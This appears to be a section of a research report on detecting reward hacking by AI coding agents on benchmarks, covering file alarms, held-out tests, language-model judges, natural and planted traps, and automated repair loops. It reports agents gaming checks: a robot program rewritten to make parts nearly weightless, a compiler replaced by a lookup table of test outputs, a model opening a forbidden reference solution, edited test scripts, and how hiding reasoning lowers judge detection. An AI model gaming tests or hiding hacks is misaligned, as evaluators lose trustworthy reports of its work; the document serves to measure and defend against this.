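The rule for what counts as cheating can greatly change a result. Ludwig and colleagues' judges found successful shortcuts in 34.0% of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's runs on SWE-bench Multilingual with the internet off and the ordinary prompt. If recall counts as honest, as Gui believes it should, the figure falls to 0.1%. Zheng and colleagues found that benchmarks also differ on whether they count a failed exploit, a minor breach of a constraint, or an honest solution that follows an abandoned exploit.

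A charge of cheating is weaker when nobody told the agent the rule, because the agent may not have knowingly broken it. Ludwig and colleagues told their judges it was critical that the agent write its own solution from scratch, but they didn't include this in the ordinary prompt they gave the agents. In that prompt, they asked for a general fix that suited the codebase and forbade the agents to edit tests or configuration files.

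Some behaviour is plainly cheating even if no written rule forbids it. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent had to write a program to make a simulated robot walk, jump and run. The agent's program also rewrote the robot's model so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which would let almost any movement satisfy the checks. A comment in the code described the result as "checker-friendly".

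### Alarms on files

The most reliable detector is a marker on a planted trap, like the file log in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, because only a real access triggers it. But an evaluator can't mark a natural flaw that nobody has noticed yet.

A marker also records what the agent did, but not whether it had a good excuse. In one run, the prompt warned Claude Opus 5 about an information leak and told the model not to exploit it. The model was trying to crack an archive's password, and its own method was too slow, so it opened the reference solution. It reasoned that it was only consulting the intended method, "distinct from the answer-leak in the test file". An evaluator can't tell from the log alone whether that distinction is reasonable.

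File-change checks are a looser version of the same idea. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues flagged any edit to the visible tests or the script that runs them. In most of the flagged cases, Gemini CLI had deleted the script after its correct solution passed, apparently to tidy up. They counted only one edit as reward hacking, because it removed the script's time limit, though the submitted solution was correct under the original script. The check couldn't catch agents that copied expected answers into their programs, since copying leaves the test files unchanged.

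In a real repository, honest agents change test files too. They add tests for their own fixes and update old tests when the correct behaviour has changed. Some changes don't come from the agent. Kim and colleagues found identical edits to configuration files in about 200 of 220 patches for tasks from Sphinx, the documentation tool. Those edits were already in the sandbox. A check that ends when the agent stops work would miss the robot program, which altered the model only when the grader ran it.

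When the flaw is unknown, an evaluator can search for anything suspicious, but most of what turns up is innocent. Kim and colleagues used automatic rules to search 2,499 runs for suspicious commands, edits and claims, and flagged 546. A language model then reviewed the flagged runs and confirmed 31 of them (5.7%) as reward hacking. The researchers had told the model in its prompt that most candidates were false positives and that it should abstain when unsure, so it may have missed some real hacks.

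Even deciding whether a commit predates the task takes care. SWE-bench numbers its Django tasks by pull request, while Django's commit messages cite ticket numbers from a separate bug tracker, so a commit with a higher number can be years older than the task. Kim and colleagues tell their judge to rely on dates first.

### Held-out tests

Held-out tests, which the agent can't see, check whether a solution that passes the visible tests also works on other inputs. They can expose a shortcut that nobody anticipated, but only if the resulting code is wrong. They can't detect a copied fix, because the fix is correct. Zheng and colleagues describe a customer-record matching task in which two agents earned full marks, one by analysing the data it had and the other by downloading the answers.

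Gabor and colleagues withheld up to ten test cases per problem. Across the three commercial agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one withheld test. Only half of these were reward hacks. Of the other seven, three were heuristic solutions that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

The held-out tests also missed three of the five hacks on the problems with sound tests. In two of those, the agent copied in some expected answers but still failed the visible tests, and in the third, Gemini edited the test script. Claude Code also submitted three heuristic solutions that passed all the visible and held-out tests, because the held-out cases came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

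*SpecBench* bases its measurement entirely on held-out tests. Agents write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine those features the way a user would.

The gap between the visible and held-out pass rates can reveal blatant cheating. In one task, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table and submitted 2,900 lines of code that looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the software managing the run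 selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

In another task, a large gap between visible and held-out test scores came from honest work. An agent built a database that handled each type of query correctly but broke when a query combined several. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. *SpecBench* reports that this was not deliberate, and that inspection of the generated programs found few deliberate exploits and far more failures to combine features.

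Two other results suggest that the gap mostly measures skill. Weaker models have larger gaps than stronger ones, although nearly all models do well on the visible tests. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. If agents were mainly gaming the visible tests, better visible tests should have narrowed the gap more consistently.

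The growth of about 28 points for each tenfold increase in code size describes the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The figure indicates how badly long projects can go wrong, not how much more often agents cheat on them.

### Language models as judges

A language model can look for cheating without being told about the flaw in advance. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 judged 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, given only the problem and the code. On the problems with sound tests, it missed none of the known hacks and raised one false alarm. On the few problems with flawed tests, it missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. GPT-5 wasn't given the tests, so code written to match the test's wrong answer probably looked like an honest mistake.

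Gabor and colleagues therefore preferred the judge to held-out tests and edit detection. But there were only 12 known hacks, and people mainly reviewed submissions that some detector had already flagged, so a hack that every detector missed probably isn't in the count. The submissions were also short competition programs. They warn that cheating is probably harder to recognise in larger codebases, noting that ImpossibleBench's judges did much worse on SWE-bench tasks than on short problems.

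For longer tasks, the judge usually reads the trajectory. Bercovich and colleagues tested how much its judgment depends on seeing the agent's reasoning. They made three versions of each hacked run in Terminal Wrench: the original, one with the reasoning rewritten to remove open mentions of hacking, and one with only the agent's actions and their results. GPT-5.4 gave each version a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared these scores with those of 2,352 honest runs.

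They report two measures. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. The detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate is the share of hacks the judge catches when the researchers set the threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of honest runs.

| What the judge sees of the hacked runs | AUC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
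|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning without mentions of hacking, and actions | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC falls only slightly because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag most honest runs. The last column is closer to what an evaluator would experience. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are hacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the judge would flag about 48 honest runs. It would catch 41 hacks if it could read the reasoning and 22 if it couldn't. Even with access to the reasoning, more than half of the runs it flagged would be honest.

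Real hacks may be harder to catch than these. The researchers told the agents to hack, so the agents had no reason to hide it. An agent that cheats spontaneously may never describe what it is doing as a shortcut. The honest runs had the same average score, 0.18, in all three comparisons, so the researchers seem to have removed the reasoning only from the hacks. If an evaluator had no access to reasoning, the honest runs would lack it too, and the detection rate could be higher or lower.

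Zheng and colleagues got a far worse result when they gave a language model the task, the trajectory and the score, and asked whether the run contained reward hacking. The model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, for an accuracy of 36.4%. They conclude that a trajectory alone doesn't contain enough information. That can't be the whole explanation, because a judge with no information should be right about half the time on a balanced sample. The small sample may have contained unusually misleading runs, or the model may have applied a different definition of cheating from the human annotators.

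Their full system also uses records from outside the sandbox, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. It gave no verdict on 12.5% of the runs and was correct on 96% of the rest. But the researchers had staged these runs, using reference solutions, agents guided towards an honest solution and replays of known exploits.

Comparing several runs of the same task may help too. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) used 517 trajectories that people had checked. GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the hacks when it could compare trajectories, and 45% when it saw them one at a time. Models found it harder to detect hacks that were wrong only in context than hacks visible in the code itself.

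### How far to trust the judges

Ludwig and colleagues checked 400 Qwen runs by hand. In 87.8% of them, the humans and a panel of AI judges agreed on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut, and in 82.3% they agreed on whether it had succeeded. Given how often each side said yes, they would have agreed on about half of the runs by chance, so the judges were clearly detecting some of the same behavior as the humans.

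The panel and the human agreed least about success in runs with the internet off and the ordinary prompt. In 18% of those runs only the panel judged the run a success, and in 12% only the human did. The human labels are imperfect too. Two of the researchers split the tasks, so only one person labelled each run, and nobody knows how often the two would have agreed.

Agreement between AI judges is even weaker evidence. In Prasad and colleagues' study of data leaks, two judges from different companies agreed on 93.6% of runs. But on 25 deliberately difficult cases labelled by people, each judge matched the human label only 19 times. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, and both contradicted the human label on five of those. Different models can make the same mistake, so adding more judges may not remove it.

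Fu and colleagues had four judges score the same 2,272 runs. The judges agreed more on how suspicious the runs were relative to each other than on how to label them. A judge may therefore be more useful for choosing which runs a person should read than for estimating how often agents cheat.

### Bad work or cheating?

The hardest shortcuts to detect look like poor but honest solutions. When Bercovich and colleagues removed mentions of hacking from the agents' reasoning, detection fell most for trivially simple methods that happened to pass and for solutions that followed the letter of the task but not its intent. An agent can produce either kind by cheating or by misunderstanding the task, and its actions may look the same either way.

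Kim and colleagues try to distinguish cheating from honest work by asking whether a patch repairs the underlying fault or only makes the reported example avoid it. One patch they call a hack makes some matrix code switch to a different method for matrices with five or more rows, because the example in the bug report starts to fail at five. But a hurried programmer might submit the same patch as a workaround and consider it acceptable. They also admit that about five of the test edits they classified as hacks may have been honest attempts to make the tests match a mistaken fix.

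Whether an evaluator counts heuristic solutions as cheating can affect the measured cheating rate more than which model is being tested. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking in the strict sense, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included.

Natural traps save the work of planting a flaw, but labelling the runs then takes more money and human review. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* labelled its 2,225 runs automatically from the file log, and the runs cost about $2,500 in total, a little over a dollar each. Zheng and colleagues' full system costs $5 to $10 per run, and they still needed three people to review each trajectory in the collection they used to test it. Such review gives a fairly clear answer when an agent has downloaded a fix or replaced a system tool, but even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether an agent cheated when it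 wrote bad code that happens to pass a weak test.

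## How many real traps are there, and how long do they last?

*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes an automatic system that produced 32,079 tasks linked to reported issues, from 3,617 repositories in 20 languages, and more than 120,000 further tasks from pull requests. Terminal Wrench's search found that 18% of its tasks were hackable, but that share isn't a reliable guide to how many repository tasks would make usable traps. It comes from command-line exercises, and a hackable task isn't necessarily a usable trap. A usable trap needs a confirmed flaw, an honest route that works and a reliable way to label what the agent did.

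### From hackable tasks to usable traps

Checking that tasks can be solved without cheating can remove many candidates. Zeng and colleagues started with the 241 SETA tasks in Terminal Wrench and kept 155 (64%). They moved each task's grader to a separate sandbox and required the task's reference solution to pass there. GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model, also had to solve the task while able to consult that solution. Some of the 86 rejected tasks may be solvable in their original form. If the other benchmarks in Terminal Wrench lost the same share, about 213 of its 331 environments would remain.

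An honest attempt can also fail because the task allows too little time or memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which some tasks ran into memory or disk limits. The maintainers raised the limits so that each reference solution had at least 1.5 times what it needed. Even in the repaired version, more than half of the agents' failed attempts were timeouts. A shortcut is weaker evidence of dishonesty if the agent took it because it couldn't finish honestly in time.

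Some tasks are also hard to label. Rajan found clearly wrong patches for 23 of the 100 tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, and another 35 tasks accepted a patch that the checks could not show to be either right or wrong. An evaluator who used those 35 tasks as traps often couldn't tell whether the agent had cheated.

### What the search costs

Bercovich and colleagues ran more than 40,000 trials to find their 331 environments, or about 120 trials per environment. They tried each task about 21 times on average, and most tasks yielded none. The second stage of the search added 6,289 runs, bringing the total to about 140 per environment.

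They don't report what this cost. The runs in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* cost about $1.12 each, and at that price 40,000 trials would cost roughly $45,000, or $135 per environment. This estimate is rough because the two projects used different models and prompts.

Flaws in hidden tests can be far cheaper to find. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times. The tests for 35 of the tasks accepted at least one patch that behaved differently from the reference. The attacks and the checks on the patches cost $14.36, or about 41 cents for each of those 35 tasks. But the attacker could read the tests, which an ordinary agent can't do, so these flaws are among the least useful for measuring temptation.

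### What can zero hacks prove?

Zhong and colleagues report 13 hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. If a new agent attempts 13 independent hackable tasks once each and never cheats, its true cheating rate on such tasks could still be well above zero.

A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with a result. It includes every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error for *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When the observed rate is zero, the condition is

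*p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

*p* ≤ 3.84/(*n* + 3.84).

For 13 tasks, the upper end is 3.84/16.84, or about 23%.

| Tasks attempted, with no hacks seen | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 13 (Terminal-Bench 2.0, as counted by Zhong and colleagues) | 22.8% |
| 47 (Terminal-Bench 2.0, as counted by Zeng and colleagues) | 7.6% |
| 213 (estimate of Terminal Wrench tasks with an honest route) | 1.8% |
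| 331 (all of Terminal Wrench) | 1.1% |

Thirteen tasks are enough to catch a frequent cheater. An agent that cheats on 30% of such tasks would get through all 13 without cheating only about 1% of the time, but one that cheats on 10% would do so about a quarter of the time. Comparing agents is harder. If a second agent cheated on three of the 13 tasks, the confidence interval for its cheating rate would run from 8% to 50%, which overlaps with the interval for the agent that never cheated.

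Showing that a model's hack rate is below 1% would take 381 tasks with no hacks, more tasks than Terminal Wrench contains. This matters because some current models cheat very rarely, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate from Gray Swan is 0.8%.

These limits also assume that the agent had a real opportunity to cheat in every task. Strong models could hack all 13 tasks when told to try. But if an ordinary agent would notice the flaw in only five of them, the other eight don't test its honesty, and the upper limit based on the remaining five is 43%.

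### Many copies of the same trap

The calculation treats each task as a separate test of the agent, but many tasks repeat the same test. Zhong and colleagues found similar exploits across different tasks and benchmarks, such as reading answers from unprotected files or replacing system programs. The 100 KernelBench tasks they worked with all use the same verifier, so an agent that knows how to manipulate the verifier's timer can do so in every task. Wang and colleagues also exploited shared flaws, so a benchmark that is 100% hackable may contain only one important trap.

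Across five benchmarks, Luo and colleagues recorded 84 violations in which GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a repository's version history, but only one for GPT-6 Astra. They can't tell whether the model or the sandboxes had changed, but either way, dozens of traps stopped catching anything at the same time.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped data. If tasks come in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between an agent's behaviour on two tasks in the same group, then *n* tasks give about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If the 331 environments formed 11 groups of about 30, a correlation of only 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 85 independent tasks. If no hacks were observed, the upper end of the interval for the hack rate would then rise from 1.1% to 4.3%. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 21 tasks, and the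 upper end would be 15%. These correlations are invented for illustration, since nobody seems to have published an estimate for real traps.

Repeating the same tasks has the same problem. Ten runs on each of 13 tasks make 130 runs, but an agent that overlooks a flaw once will probably overlook it again.

### How traps stop working

Many traps disappear because people repair them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated audits and exploit testing before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues then used AI agents to gather evidence, classify each defect and propose a repair, which the maintainers had to approve. The resulting version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, revised 28 of the 89 tasks.

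Of those 28 tasks, 43% had broken because something they depended on outside the benchmark, such as a software package, website or online service, had changed since the release. Such changes can ruin a natural trap even if the flaw remains, because an honest solution may stop working.

Repairs also miss flaws. Most of the 28 tasks had a mismatch between the instruction and the tests. In one, the agent had to speed up a database query, but the verifier rejected any change to the database file, a rule missing from the instruction. Fixing such mismatches mainly helps honest agents and can leave in place tests that accept wrong work. Rajan found four wrong solutions among passing runs on Terminal-Bench 2, and version 2.1 fixes none of the weaknesses that let them pass. Many weak tests also remained in SWE-Bench Pro after Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on it.

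Newer benchmarks may offer fewer traps. Rajan could hack nine of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, two of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and one of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science, using one or two attempts per task in each setting. A longer search would probably find more, so these shares aren't comparable with Terminal Wrench's 18%. Audits like this also remove traps, because the flaws they find get fixed. Rajan has already proposed a fix for each of the nine DeepSWE tasks, and the maintainers of Terminal-Bench-Science have fixed theirs.

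Published exploits, including the thousands recorded in Terminal Wrench, can also enter training data. A model trained on them might repeat them, or might recognise the tasks and behave unusually well.

Stronger models may also have less need to cheat. On the 102 Terminal Bench tasks that Zeng and colleagues used, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 93.1% of its honest attempts. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, agents opened the planted files more often on tasks that took longer to solve honestly. So a trap in an easy task may catch fewer agents, but it can still be useful. With the ordinary prompt, Opus 5 opened the planted files in almost a third of its runs.

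As models improve, an old flaw can also reveal more cheating for a while. Luo and colleagues compared successive models on the original SWE-Bench Pro, counting only tasks that every compared model from the same developer had passed. Confirmed cheating rose from 24% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to none of 96 tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

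Part of the fall is due to how Luo and colleagues counted. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it instead, which removes the task from the comparison. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate fell from 67% to 11%. Access to the network and version history may also have differed between runs. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

### How quickly can automatic repair close a flaw?

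Blocking a known exploit often leaves the underlying flaw unfixed. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the ten benchmarks they had audited, and almost none of the original exploits worked afterward. But when they reran their auditing system, BenchJack, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. On four of the better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10%.

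Luo and colleagues saw a similar problem in one SWE-Bench Pro task. After they removed the protected commit from the task's version history, the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the sandbox, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts.

Zhong and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and repair with what they call a hacker-fixer loop. One agent tries to pass a task's verifier without doing the work. Another edits the verifier to reject the hack, and a solver checks whether an honest solution still passes. If it does, the edit stays and the attacker tries again. The loop ends after three failed attacks in a row or after ten rounds. Gemini 3 Flash made the attacks and repairs, and the researchers tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

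When asked to carry out 15 publicly documented exploits on KernelBench, the stronger model had a success rate of 62% before the repairs and 0% afterwards. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, its success rate with eight documented exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. When it had to find its own exploits on Terminal Bench, its success rate fell from 39% to 17%.

The shared verifier helps explain the difference. On KernelBench, a repair for one task can protect all the others. The final verifier for the task the researchers examined contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal Bench's tasks have more varied verifiers, and the most effective of the eight exploits still worked in 73% of attempts after the repairs.

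Some flaws can't be fixed in the verifier. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the sandbox this looks the same as ordinary deletion. Traps like this will last until somebody redesigns the evaluation.

Repairs can also block honest solutions. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the researchers saved money by using only the reference solution to check that honest solutions could pass, and the repairs blocked a standard way of submitting code that the reference didn't use. The final verifier rejected every honest attempt until the researchers relaxed it in an extra step.

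In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues published a stronger version. It first moves the verifier to a separate sandbox and copies over only the files the task is supposed to produce. It then runs up to 15 rounds of attack and repair, with the attacker able to read the verifier's code. Before accepting a repair, it reviews the change, reruns known honest solutions and has a fresh agent solve the task. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded before and after the whole process.

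| Benchmark | Hacking without help | Hacking with descriptions of known exploits | Hacking with the verifier's code | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.7% → 15.9% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 93.1% → 0.0% | 67.9% → 0.0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |

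Much of the improvement came from moving the verifier. On Terminal Bench, that step alone reduced success with known exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%.

Before the repairs, Opus 5 could hack 295 of the 310 tasks without help. Afterwards, it failed all three attempts on 201 of those 295 (68%). Three failures are weak evidence about any one task, since the Wilson interval for the hack rate still reaches 56%, but the overall drop is large. The repairs were also cheap, averaging $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, not counting some of the reviewing. Terminal Bench's official repository has adopted an earlier version of the loop to look for exploits in its tasks.

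The repairs were most effective against exploits that an agent can find or read about without seeing the verifier. Opus 5 could exploit many of the remaining flaws only when it had the verifier's code. An ordinary agent usually doesn't have that code, so these flaws are less useful as natural traps.

### Repairing a benchmark or keeping its flaws

Benchmark maintainers have good reasons to repair flaws quickly. Companies use the scores to choose models, and developers who train on flawed tasks may reward cheating. But once a flaw is fixed, researchers can't test whether the next model would exploit it. A researcher could keep a new flaw secret and continue using it as a trap, but other people would then keep publishing unreliable scores.

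In Terminal Wrench, Bercovich and colleagues avoid this choice by keeping a copy of each hackable task in its original form, along with the recorded attacks. Maintainers can use the collection as a list of tasks to fix, and researchers can still run later models on the unrepaired versions.

A frozen copy can still break, because the websites and package servers that a task may rely on aren't frozen with it. Outside changes of this kind broke tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Evaluators would need to rerun the honest solutions from time to time to check that they still pass. The copies and the attacks are also public, so future models may learn from them. Keeping the collection private would slow that learning, but then maintainers couldn't use it and outsiders couldn't check the labels.

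### How the cost compares with planted traps

Planting traps in existing tasks is much cheaper than searching for real ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* uses a script that can add the answer folder and file alarms to any task in a common format. Running all five models on the 89 tasks with one prompt would cost about $500, including the labels.

Running five models once on each of Terminal Wrench's 331 environments would take 1,655 runs and, at the same price per run, cost about $1,900. Labeling those runs with Zheng and colleagues' detection system, at $5 to $10 per run, would add $8,000 to $17,000. The original search is already paid for, but evaluators will need a new one as the collection ages.

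Repairs that remove natural traps also make planted ones more reliable, because they leave fewer accidental flaws for the file alarms to miss.

The 89 tasks are not independent tests, because every task contained the same folder of planted files. When the prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol not to access solutions or tests, it opened the planted files in none of the tasks. The Wilson formula puts the upper end of its rate at 4.1%, but that formula assumes independent tests. The result is good evidence that the model obeys that instruction about that folder, and much weaker evidence about any other shortcut.
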